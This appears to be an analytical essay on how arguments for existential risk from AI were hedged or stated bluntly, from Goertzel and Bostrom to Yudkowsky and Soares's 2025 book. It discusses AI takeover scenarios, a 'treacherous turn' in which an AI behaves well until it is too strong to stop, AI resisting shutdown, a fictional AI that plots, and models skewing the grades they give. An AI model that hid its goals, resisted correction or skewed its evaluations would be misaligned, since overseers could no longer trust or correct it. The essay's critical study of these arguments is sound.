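A critic can now accept the first claim and reject the second, which makes the point of disagreement clear. The list also shows that the third claim has no probability attached, only the word "could". If "substantial" means 50% and "good" means 60%, the chance of reaching human-level AI by 2100 and then having an intelligence explosion is 30%, but the chance of catastrophe by this route might be anything from just above zero to nearly 30%.

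In a published exchange with Muehlhauser in 2012, Goertzel said he agreed with most of the paper, but that its third claim was "hedged in such a way as to be almost obvious". People from the institute had told him far more extreme things in person. He recalled Salamon telling his students in 2010 that superhuman AI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers based it on an explicit theory of Friendliness. He said that when he pressed her for an argument, she retreated to saying that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

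Muehlhauser replied that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write up arguments for it or for "whatever I end up believing" once he had formalised them. This is good evidence that he wanted more than respectable wording, because he accepted that writing the argument out might change the conclusion.

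Yudkowsky also came to present his case as numbered claims. The economist Bryan Caplan answered one such list point by point on Econlib (2016). He disagreed "in spirit" with Yudkowsky's claim that there was a possible avenue by which AI could become very powerful. He said that, taken literally, Yudkowsky's scenarios are always possible, and he wished Yudkowsky had given a probability and a time frame. The numbering helped Caplan find the claim he wanted to reject, but he could not reject it outright because it asserted only a possibility.

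### Bostrom's preface

A supporter of the restatement can also argue that hedged claims are more accurate, because nobody knows how advanced AI will turn out. The preface of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) states this view most fully. He writes that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong" and that he may have missed something important enough to invalidate some or all of his conclusions. He apologises for an "unsightly smudge" of words such as "possibly", "could well" and "almost certainly", but says he placed each one carefully and deliberately.

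An author can consistently call each claim in a book very likely and say that many of them are probably wrong. Someone who makes 100 claims and is 90% sure of each should expect about ten to be false. Bostrom thinks the individual qualifiers are not enough, because a single overlooked consideration could undermine many claims at once, so he adds a general warning about the whole book.

He doesn't conclude that readers should worry less. He believes the alternatives in the literature are substantially worse, including the "null hypothesis" that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now. He also makes bold claims alongside the qualifiers. On the preceding page he says that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it, after which "our fate would be sealed". Near the end of the book, he compares humanity to children playing with a bomb and says that the chances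 of everyone putting it down "seem almost negligible".

Qualifiers report uncertainty accurately only if readers can tell how uncertain the author is. One of Bostrom's better examples is his forecast about the board game Go, quoted in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), a blogger's selection of quotations. He wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan, or grade, a year, and that if this continued, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Bostrom had stated a rate and a condition, so readers could see that his forecast was wrong because progress had sped up. They could not have learned this from the true but vaguer claim that programs could one day beat the champion. The error also shows that a cautious forecast can make a development look further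 away than it is.

### Who has to prove what

Refuting one argument for safety doesn't show that there is any danger. A town council that learns its inspector never visited the bridge has less reason to think the bridge is safe, but no evidence that it will fall.

Defenders of the restatement reply that the burden of proof has moved. Armstrong concludes that there are "no shortcuts" and that people who want to know what a superintelligence will do must find out its goals or work out how to give it the goals they want. Someone who calls a machine safe therefore has to offer a reason other than its intelligence. Bostrom's remark about the null hypothesis supports this, because ignoring superintelligence is also a decision that needs justification.

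That is a sensible rule about who should produce evidence before anyone switches the machine on, but it isn't an estimate of how likely a disaster is. Suppose someone is 95% sure that intelligence guarantees morality, and thinks the risk of disaster without that guarantee would be 10%. Their estimate of the risk is 0.5% (5% of 10%), and it rises to 10% if they stop believing in the guarantee. If they think other safeguards would keep the risk without the guarantee at 0.1%, their estimate rises only from 0.005% to 0.1%. The estimate becomes twenty times as high in both cases, but whether the result is alarming depends on the other safeguards, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover.

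The rule also applies to the institute. Karnofsky demanded evidence from anyone who called a Friendly design safe, and he quoted a comparison with cryptography by Wei Dai, a Less Wrong contributor. Cryptographers have spent decades proving that systems are secure, and they still find mistakes in the proofs or in the definitions of security behind them. Karnofsky thought the comparison understated the problem, because programmers could implement their intended values perfectly and then discover that those values were catastrophic.

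A developer might be able to meet the burden without a finished solution. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accepts that AI raises problems nobody can solve yet, but distinguishes unsolved problems that people can rationally expect to solve from those they can't. A bridge builder who has not yet designed the last span may have excellent reasons to expect success. Such expectations usually come from fields where people can fail and try again. Bostrom writes that with superintelligence it looks as though "we will only get one chance". If he is right, past engineering successes are weak evidence that these problems will be solved. Agar's point is strong if early failures turn out to be small and correctable.

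The burden of proof might also be impossible to meet. The legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's defence of AI risk to sceptical theism, which holds that humans cannot judge whether God has good reasons for allowing suffering, so the suffering they see is not evidence against God. In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", a machine with bad goals behaves well until it is too strong to stop, so good behaviour is poor evidence of good goals. If nothing could count as evidence that a machine was safe, telling developers to prove it safe would amount to telling them not to build it. That may be good advice, but it would need an argument that the danger is large enough, which shifting the burden of proof was supposed to make unnecessary. Defenders can avoid this problem by saying in advance what evidence would satisfy them, such as a reliable way to read a machine's goals from its inner workings.

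## The view that the qualified theses do not support the alarm

Bryan Caplan accepted most of what both theses assert and still saw little to worry about. In his 2016 reply to Yudkowsky's numbered list, Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and answered the item on instrumental convergence with only "Agree". He then rejected the conclusion that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. He wrote that no creature, group or species is automatically nice, including humanity, so this was "a flimsy reason to worry". Caplan argued that Yudkowsky needed a different premise, that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice".

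Critics of the Oxford restatement make a similar complaint about Bostrom and Armstrong. They argue that the philosophers made the theses easier to defend by weakening them, but that readers kept drawing the strong conclusion.

Caplan found his substitute premise plausible, but only because he expected governments to build nasty AIs on purpose, and these scared him no more than nasty governments already do. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because nasty people mostly face others about as clever as they are, and an AI with a large enough lead would not. Caplan doubted that any AI would gain such a lead quickly, and this doubt justifies his calm better than anything he says about niceness.

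Yudkowsky answered in the comments under Caplan's post. He conceded that "possibility" means nothing here and that "only probabilities matter". He then asked whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximiser would be harmless even if it was smarter than people, that it would never become much smarter, or that nobody would build one unless a government wanted it. Caplan had agreed that the machine would want people's atoms, so he could hardly call it harmless. The other two answers would each be a reason to stay calm, and neither thesis rules them out. Yudkowsky didn't offer the list as his whole case, though, and went straight on to give further reasons why the problem might be hard to solve.

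### Goertzel's review

In 2010 Goertzel complained that nobody would set out an argument for the Scary Idea. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he complained that the wording of Bostrom's book left him nothing definite to dispute. One example was the phrase "in principle" in the orthogonality thesis. Goertzel replied that classical thermodynamics also allows, in principle, that a person's head could rearrange itself into a three-headed robot chicken that admires Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that.

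Goertzel treats the instrumental convergence thesis the same way, asking whether its "wide range" of goals and "broad spectrum" of agents mean 10%, 90%, 1% or 0.01%. He says neither Bostrom nor anyone else knows enough to give even a rough figure.

The text supports this criticism. A developer who read that a "broad spectrum" of agents would resist being switched off would not learn how likely the next system is to do so. But Goertzel goes too far when he says that one can't really argue with the details, because he argues with them himself for several paragraphs. He suggests, for example, that if powerful AIs ever fought for supremacy, those willing to build successors quite unlike themselves would beat those intent on preserving their own goals.

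Goertzel also found nearly all of the book's core ideas in Yudkowsky's writing, often in a "more plain-spoken and extreme form" that made the claims clearer. Blunt claims are easier to criticize, but Yudkowsky seldom gave numbers. Goertzel notes that both Bostrom and Yudkowsky use words such as "probably" and "almost surely" where they have no figures. His own estimate is no more exact, since he says only that he thinks the odds of advanced AI killing everyone are "not that high".

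Goertzel's most serious charge is that Bostrom suggests a probability he never states. Goertzel finds no sentence in the book that says AI built by ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone, but he thinks the "undertone" is there throughout. He points to the title of chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", and to the lack of a chapter on whether the default outcome is utopia. He also says that Bostrom keeps drifting from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification.

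### The wording of chapter 8

Bostrom opens chapter 8 by promising only the "outlines of an argument" for fearing that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of building a superintelligent machine. He qualifies each step of the argument, which combines the two theses with a further premise that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let it control the world.

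| Step | Bostrom's wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The first superintelligence "might obtain" a decisive advantage | How likely such a lead is |
| Goals | "Absent a special effort", it "may" have a random or very simple goal | Whether people make the effort, and how often it works |
| Means | "In many situations", it would have reason to seek unlimited resources and remove threats | Which situations, and whether the first superintelligence will be in one |
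| Outcome | It "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct" | How easily |

Goertzel is right that Bostrom never states in the chapter that doom is probable. Bostrom admits to "loose ends", mainly whether a project could stop its machine from gaining the advantage or give it goals that people could accept. The answers are most of what anyone would need to estimate the risk.

The word "default" makes the claim sound more like a forecast than it is. A default is what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90% without such an effort and 5% with one. Catastrophe is then the default, however likely people are to make the effort. If there is a 95% chance that they will, the overall risk is about 9% (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05). If there is a 50% chance, the overall risk is nearly 48%.

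The charge that Bostrom drifts from his qualified claims also has some support. In chapter 8 he calls catastrophe "a plausible default outcome". Twelve pages later, at the start of chapter 9, he twice calls it "the default outcome" and asks how people might avoid it. Both sentences begin with "if", so he hasn't strictly asserted anything new. But he says in the preface that he placed every qualifier deliberately, so readers can fairly point out that "plausible" is missing.

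Some critics accuse Bostrom of a fallacy, inferring that a dangerous goal is probable because it is possible. They ask why else he would bring up a thesis as weak as orthogonality. Bostrom's text doesn't support this accusation. He uses the thesis only to say that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share human values. He then adds a separate engineering claim, that a machine that values only the digits of pi is "no less possible—and in fact technically a lot easier" to build. He bases his conclusion that the first superintelligence may have such a goal on this second claim.

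He doesn't commit the fallacy, though he could have warned readers against it, and the premise his argument depends on is weaker than the thesis he presents with it. Even people who share his fears have since dropped that premise. Yudkowsky and Soares now expect training to produce complicated, weird goals. These would still be dangerous, but for a different reason.

Bostrom makes his boldest claim about testing. Because an AI with bad goals could behave well until its treacherous turn, he concludes without hedging that methods based on watching behaviour "are defeated in the case of superintelligence". Goertzel replies that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn, but that there is no reason to think it especially likely. He adds that researchers could look in AIs below human level for the conditions that produce one.

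Bostrom's treacherous turn is a good argument against lowering an estimate of risk when an AI passes a test, but it gives no reason to start with a high estimate, so it can't justify alarm on its own. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI has bad goals, and expects it to pass the test whether or not its goals are bad. After it passes, they should still think the chance is 10%.

Bostrom offers something closer to a reason when he lists goals that look safe but aren't. For example, a machine told to make a fixed number of paperclips might never stop counting them. He says people can persuade themselves they have a solution far more easily than they can find one, though he doesn't claim that none exists. This bears on probability because it suggests that well-meaning developers will often be wrong about their own designs. Goertzel objects that the examples show a problem with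 AIs built to maximise an explicit goal, not with AIs that absorb human values by dealing with people, though he grants that the second kind could also learn the wrong lessons.

### What readers took away

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named a pattern of argument after the motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey was the land where people wanted to live, and the motte was a fortified mound next to it, cramped but easy to defend. Someone who argues this way makes an attractive but doubtful claim, retreats to a dull but safe one when challenged, and returns to the first once the challenger has gone.

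In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), Sasha Cooper accuses people in the effective altruism movement, which directs money and careers towards problems it considers most important, of doing this with orthogonality. Cooper separates three claims:

- The motte is that almost any motives could in theory go with high intelligence, so AI won't necessarily be benign.
- The "inner bailey" is that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly, so caution is wise.
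- The "outer bailey" is that intelligence and motives have almost no relationship, so AI is extremely unlikely to turn out friendly.

The strongest version of the claim about AI risk depends on treating an AI's motives as a random draw from all possible motives. Only a tiny fraction of possible motives are compatible with human survival, so a random draw would almost certainly produce some other kind.

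Cooper puts part of the blame on the name "orthogonality thesis". On a popular statistics forum, the favourite answers explain "orthogonal" as "not correlated". People had also answered Cooper's doubts about the level of risk by paraphrasing Bostrom's image of intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes, as though the image were an argument. But quantities plotted on perpendicular axes can still be related. Height and weight can be plotted this way, for example, and taller people tend to weigh more.

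To find out how common the misreading was, Cooper ran two small online polls. In one, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals, but some may have meant only that neither logically determines the other. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, but an early comment calling the statistical reading clearly false may have put people off choosing it. The polls settled very little, and Cooper's best guess was that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis misread it.

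The published examples that Cooper later added are better evidence. A paper on emergency foods, co-written by Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford for years, cites Bostrom for the statement that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary". The philosopher William MacAskill, describing the scenario most associated with *Superintelligence*, writes that the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. In chapter 8 of the book, Bostrom says only that they "could easily" be unlike human ones. If careful academics strengthen the claim when they repeat it, readers in a hurry probably do too.

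Several people objected in the comments under Cooper's post. Steven Byrnes, who expects AI to go badly, said that the motte is the orthogonality thesis, and that experts had always relied on other arguments to show that the problem is hard. He doubted that many people thought otherwise. Another reader then wrote that, until that day, they had believed the thesis was the main reason researchers were concerned. Someone else complained that the motte refuted no one, because nobody sane had ever thought an unfriendly AI logically impossible. However, Kornai had come close to that view in his argument from Gewirth.

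Shackel's "motte and bailey" label fits a person who switches between a weak claim and a strong one, not an author who makes the weak claim and a reader who believes the strong one. Bostrom makes only the weak claim for nearly all of the 2012 paper, and Cooper doesn't think Bostrom or Armstrong meant to mislead anyone. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom goes beyond it but states the extra premises he uses. The charge applies best to the conversations that prompted the post, in which people defended a high estimate of risk with a thesis that doesn't include one.

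### Most possible designs

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, does not dispute either thesis as usually stated, but he objects that many presentations of AI risk treated the two as nearly sufficient to show that the risk is high. In an interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), he tries to identify exactly where the reasoning fails. He criticizes the inference that a technology will probably have some property because most possible ways of building it have that property.

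Garfinkel uses aeroplane windows as a counterexample. If each of a plane's 100 windows could be open or shut, there would be 2^100 possible arrangements, and only one would have every window shut. Nearly all possible planes therefore have at least one window open in flight, but it would be silly to expect this of real ones. He makes the same point about goals. The atoms in a room can be scattered in far more ways than they can form intact furniture, so most possible preferences about those atoms would involve tearing everything apart. People rarely want that, because evolution didn't pick their preferences at random.

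He concludes that a forecaster should ask whether the process that produces a technology favours harmless versions of it. This applies to the outer bailey and to any attempt to read Turner and colleagues' count of reward functions as a prediction.

The comparison with planes is imperfect because anyone can see whether a window is open, but a developer who wants an AI to have harmless goals may be unable to tell whether it does. Garfinkel's partial answer is that if AI improves gradually, weaker systems should go wrong in minor ways before any system is powerful enough to destroy the world. He still wanted the field of AI safety to keep growing, but he was uneasy that millions of dollars and many careers had shifted because of arguments that hardly any sceptics had examined point by point.

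### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon have a more ambitious objection. They think the standard argument fails as a matter of logic, so that better estimates of probability wouldn't rescue it. They set it out like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a real possibility, and humans would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

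In "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" (2021), Müller and Cannon are willing to accept both premises, but they think the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between them, which would make the argument invalid. The premise about control concerns a superintelligence that is better than humans in virtually every field, while the premise about goals treats intelligence only as skill at finding the means to a given end.

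Müller and Cannon argue that neither the broad nor the narrow meaning of "intelligence" works in both premises of the argument for AI risk, because a mind with broad intelligence could revise its goals and a machine with only narrow intelligence could not take over.

Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous only because it looks beyond the board, at its power supply and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon call this changing the frame. A general may do this by deciding to lose a battle to win the war, whereas a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. They ask why a machine that can consider its electricity supply should be unable to consider whether winning at chess matters. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that is supposed to be able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", and they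 find the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

The best reply is Häggström's. Besides pointing out that a paperclip maximiser would judge a new goal by counting paperclips, he distinguishes considering a thought from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything a human can, but greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means "important for winning at Go", it is also false that anything is more important than winning at Go. If someone restates the thought in neutral terms, such as that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments more often, the machine can agree and carry on.

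On this account, "intelligence" can have the same broad meaning in both premises. The machine can be better than people at moral philosophy and still not care about the results.

Cannon invited more objections in an online post, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One reader imagined a person who knows that all of humanity will be tortured forever unless white wins a particular game of Go, and that everyone else in sight is an unconscious simulation. This person would bribe the opponent, seek power and refuse to be switched off, while understanding ethics perfectly. The example shows that someone with broad intelligence can pursue one aim without restraint, but the person has an excellent moral reason for that aim, so it doesn't show that the aim would survive reflection without one.

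Another reader offered a version of AIXI, Armstrong's starting point, as an example of a superintelligence whose goal never changes. The authors answered that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it doesn't count. This answer is fair and does not affect Häggström's reply.

They also wrote in the discussion that they interpret Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to mean that an AI "cannot consider" whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A reader replied that an agent can consider any proposition without being motivated by it, and that this is consistent with the thesis. Bostrom's definition supports the reader, so this criticism of his paper fails.

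Their reconstruction also makes a stronger claim than the original, in which Bostrom wrote "might" (chapter 8). A commenter noted that most people who worry about AI believe that a superintelligence *could* escape control, and that only the more pessimistic add that this is unacceptably likely. The authors confirmed in the same thread that they had meant "definitely", but allowed that the argument might not need it.

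With "could" in the premise, the argument is valid but its conclusion is modest. Häggström points out that a risk is any probability above zero. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that moral truth would restrain a superintelligence should therefore halve their estimate of the danger, not abandon it. He does not want readers to take "nonzero" to mean "tiny". He puts the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%, and refers readers to a book for his reasons.

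## The view that qualification understates the danger

Since 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which made the early claims, has been repeating them more bluntly. Goertzel thought Bostrom's careful wording suggested a high probability without stating one. MIRI objects that careful wording lets people who believe the probability is high avoid saying so.

### Saying what one believes

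In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, gave three reasons for rejecting several people's advice to be more diplomatic and save her credibility. First, plenty of organisations already take the diplomatic approach, and she says many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but give a "watered-down version" in public. Second, audiences notice when someone is manipulating them. Third, MIRI wants governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide, and she doesn't believe a softened message could persuade them to do something so drastic.

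Soares makes a similar argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). By courage he means naming what one thinks is the main problem, which a speaker can do politely. One of his examples is telling someone that AI "is your most likely cause of death". He considers it cowardly to say that even a very small chance deserves attention because the consequences are huge, when the speaker believes the chance is substantial.

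He objects even to the word "risks". In his view, someone who sees a car heading for a cliff should shout "STOP", not suggest a talk about "gravity risks". He also complains that the phrase "extreme risks" lets a speaker treat the danger as tiny one day and large the next. Goertzel made much the same complaint about "wide range", though he thought the danger was smaller than the wording suggested.

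Soares also thinks mild proposals make listeners doubt the danger. SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had urged its drafters to say outright that AI threatens extinction. He argues that people who really believed everyone was going to die wouldn't ask for annual reports. He admits the episode doesn't settle the matter, since one of the drafters concluded the bill was already slightly too controversial.

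A warning that something "cannot be ruled out" is also hard to act on, because the same is true of many other disasters. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), lists several that would change everything if real, including falling sperm counts, dying bees and collapsing birth rates. Most people don't have time to investigate them all, so they wait for firmer evidence. Alexander does this himself and doesn't think it is stupid, because fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions. A bare statement that AI could cause extinction invites the same response. But a modest probability could also be a reason to act, so this argument counts against vague warnings more than cautious ones.

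The argument from honesty is similarly limited, because it applies only to people who understate what they believe. In all three of his examples of cowardice, Soares notes that the speaker privately thinks the danger is serious. A lobbyist who expects extinction but talks only about bioterrorism breaks his rule, but Bostrom's preface to *Superintelligence* doesn't if Bostrom was as unsure as he said. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book, Soares again criticises people who change the subject, for instance to job losses or data centres' water use.

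Understatement can mislead even when it is sincere. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill wrote that the risk of a misaligned AI taking over was "enormously important". Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded in *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), believing that MacAskill was more or less calling on governments to sit back and let the race continue. MacAskill said this was wrong. He puts existential risk from AI between 1% and 10%, and was willing to call the current situation crazy.

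Bensinger explained that "enormously important" might have been a polite way to describe a risk of 1 in 10,000. He also wondered if it was "the Oxford-philosopher way" of saying that the situation was insane. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thought the review was clear and Bensinger had misread it. Even so, Bensinger works on this subject, and the low end of MacAskill's range was 1%, a hundred times higher than 1 in 10,000. This is an example of academic understatement hiding a speaker's concern, and a percentage would have prevented the mistake.

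### The claim in the title

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out conditions in the book's full claim. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if any group creates a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and an understanding of AI close to today's (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

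The academic restatements narrow the scope of the early claims without lowering the probability or dropping the recommendation. They are like a warning that a bridge will fall under heavy lorries and that the council must keep the lorries off.

Yudkowsky and Soares also leave the date open. Soares told the Carnegie Endowment that superintelligence might arrive that year or take ten years, and that its eventual arrival is much easier to predict. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, separates the title claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from two others in the book: that humanity may plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and that people should take dramatic action to stop this. He describes MIRI's forecast as one of conditional doom and also "conditional hope". The book is more hedged than Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, which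 said survival was "unattainable".

| Claim | What it covers | What it predicts | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scary Idea, in Goertzel's words (2010) | Advanced general AI without a provably safe design | The human race ends | "Highly likely" |
| Bostrom's two theses (2012) | Nearly all combinations of intelligence and goal; many intelligent agents | High intelligence can go with bad goals; many agents seek survival and resources | "In principle"; "likely" |
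| Bostrom's chapter 8 (2014) | The first superintelligence, if nobody makes a special effort | Humanity quickly becomes extinct | "Could easily" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding | Everyone dies | "Will" |

The 2025 claim is bolder about the outcome than the Scary Idea, but it covers fewer machines. It wouldn't cover a machine built by very different methods, even one that nobody had proved safe. Yudkowsky has also said that he isn't asking for proof. In a passage Bensinger quotes, he says he would settle for good reason to believe that a powerful AI "will not kill literally everyone".

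How much the narrower scope matters depends on what people are going to build. Bostrom made his boldest claims about a machine with no rivals and didn't estimate how likely one was. AI companies are already trying to build superintelligence with current techniques, so Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions exclude little of what is planned.

The phrase "anything remotely like" makes the claim hard to test. If a company changed its methods several times, built a superintelligence in 2035, and nobody died, defenders of the book could say that the methods were no longer remotely like those of 2025. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who work at an AI company and so have an interest in the answer, called their criticism of the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). That title fairly describes this part of the claim, unless the book's defenders say in advance which changes would put a method outside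 it.

### What the book adds about training

Neither Goertzel's four premises nor Bostrom's two theses explain how the usual way of building AI affects the goals it ends up with. Yudkowsky's tank story was about this effect, which is also the main subject of the first part of the 2025 book.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that modern AI is "grown, not crafted". Engineers arrange billions of numbers into a mathematical structure, then run a fairly simple procedure that adjusts them as it works through trillions of words. The finished numbers determine how the system behaves, but nobody can tell what it will do by reading them. Kraus recounts the comparison with parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

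The next step in the argument is that training a system to succeed also trains it to behave as if it wants things, even if it has no feelings. A chess program that defends its queen wins more games, so training strengthens that behaviour. This reasoning gives a reason to expect agents with goals, whereas Omohundro assumed them in his definition of AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that an AI's wants will differ from what its trainers had in mind. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans came to want sugar, sex and status, and they later invented contraception. In an example that Alexander retells, a company trains a chatbot called Mink to keep its users engaged. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and makes them chat all day. In a more complicated version, it prefers artificial chat partners and has no use for people. In another,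 it finds that strings of nonsense excite it more than any conversation, much as opioids affect people more strongly than ordinary pleasures. All these versions would look like the same good chatbot during training.

The orthogonality thesis allows all these versions of Mink, but the argument about training gives a reason to expect something like one of them. Training selects for behaviour, and many different sets of wants produce the same behaviour, so an AI's wants will probably differ somewhat from the intended ones. It is much less clear that they will nearly always differ enough to be fatal.

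Tests on a weak AI may not show how it will behave once it is powerful. Bensinger imagines someone who says that a general can never stage a coup because he gets only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, tests on a general who is too weak to rebel are poor evidence of what he will do when he is strong enough. Bostrom described the same problem as the treacherous turn, but Bensinger adds that the AI itself will probably have changed in important ways by the time it is powerful. A fix that worked on the weaker version could then fail even if that version had been hiding nothing. Kraus replies that no clear reason is given for expecting a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that are too powerful to stop. If there is no such break, developers could keep using each generation to make the next one safer.

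The argument no longer depends on two of Goertzel's premises, the fragility of human values and a hard takeoff. In a private message that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky said the book doesn't rely heavily on the fragility of human values, because current methods are too crude to get close to those values. Bensinger compares a slow takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a long story about an AI called Sable, which begins plotting during a 16-hour run on difficult mathematics. Reviewers have read the story differently. Alexander thinks Sable changes from safe to dangerous too suddenly, because of a new technique that seems designed to justify the authors' expectations. Bensinger says that the book bases the run on o3, a real OpenAI model, and that Sable then gets stuck at about human level. He also guessed that real systems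 would soon be able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, as Sable can.

### Whether the argument supports the confidence

Kraus calls the book's thesis unproven. He points out that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. He adds that a hostile superintelligence might fail, for example if billions of other capable AI agents didn't all side with it. He thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could help with safety research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to have useful ideas and tame enough not to kill anyone.

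Even a claim as weak as "hard to rule out" is a serious problem for an author who has written "will". If Yudkowsky and Soares had written "will probably", critics would have to show that people were more likely than not to survive. Because they wrote "will", a critic only has to show one way of surviving that has a reasonable chance of working. Bostrom protected himself from this objection by claiming less.

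Bensinger says that current safety work is insufficient but not irrelevant. In his reply, MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it will remain insufficient, even with help from advanced AI and extra time. Bensinger argues that engineers normally reach reliable methods by failing repeatedly, and that they can't do this when one failure kills everyone. That is a good reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't show that trouble is almost certain.

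Harms gives a different answer in a reply to a blogger who had multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% risk of catastrophe. He says the book's thesis is about what will happen if someone builds superintelligence, not about how confident readers should be. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has probably made a mistake, because no single short book on a controversial subject should make anyone that sure. The authors' pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding them.

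This is a reasonable defence of the authors, but it is hard to reconcile with MIRI's advice to speak plainly. Listeners normally take a flat "everyone dies" to mean that the speaker is nearly certain, and here they can't examine most of the experience behind that certainty. Alexander describes MIRI as "kind of cagey" about its probability of extinction, which he guesses is between 95% and 99%. Yudkowsky did once tell the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. If speakers should state the probability they hold, a figure like that belongs beside the title claim. The blogger showed that blunt language doesn't require a high estimate. He called even his 2.6% insane, and Harms praised him for it.

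Other critics object to particular steps in the argument. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds premises that the authors don't fully explain. The reviewer in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* thought they never showed that a capable AI must want things, but later added some evidence that supports them. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when they learned that a bad grade would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when a good grade would. Something besides the quality of the work was affecting the grades. If the models did want something, it was to spare someone from punishment, and that wish is unlikely to lead to extinction.

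*The statement "IABIED" is true* (Kendiukhov, 2025) points out that a weak book can have a true title. The reviews therefore cast more doubt on whether the book shows that everyone will die than on whether that conclusion is true.

In his exchange with Bensinger, Shlegeris said that much weaker claims were the ones that mattered for decisions, and that the book emphasized a stronger claim it failed to justify. Bensinger largely agreed about the weaker claims. He cared far more about whether people thought the situation was crazy and a slowdown might be needed than about whether they put the risk at 20–50% or higher. But if the weaker claims are enough, the book's near-certainty makes its case easier to attack without adding much to its practical conclusion.

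Near-certainty could also damage MIRI's credibility. Duleba accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term, but expected its reputation for straight talking to survive. He was addressing the risk of seeming extreme, though MIRI could also lose credibility by seeming wrong. The title claim has no date, so years without a disaster can't refute it, but listeners may still treat each one as a failed prediction, especially if they remember the title without its conditions. MacAskill thinks some damage has already happened, since a potential large donor to AI safety dismissed the whole field as a campaign to stop AI.

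### Bostrom's answer in 2026

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published early in 2026, Bostrom reverses the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone now alive will otherwise die of old age or something else. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

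His simplest model supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once increases life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, or *p* < 97.1%

The model favours launching at a 90% risk, because people could then expect 140 more years on average, but not at Yudkowsky's 99.5%, where they could expect only seven. The difference between "very probably" and "almost certainly" therefore matters a great deal in this model, contrary to what Bensinger suggested.

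The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, falling to 33.3% if success would raise life expectancy only to 60 years. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is nearly 14 years when the risk starts at 80% and about eight months when it starts at 20%. All these results count only people already alive, and Bostrom says that a full answer would have to consider other important factors too.

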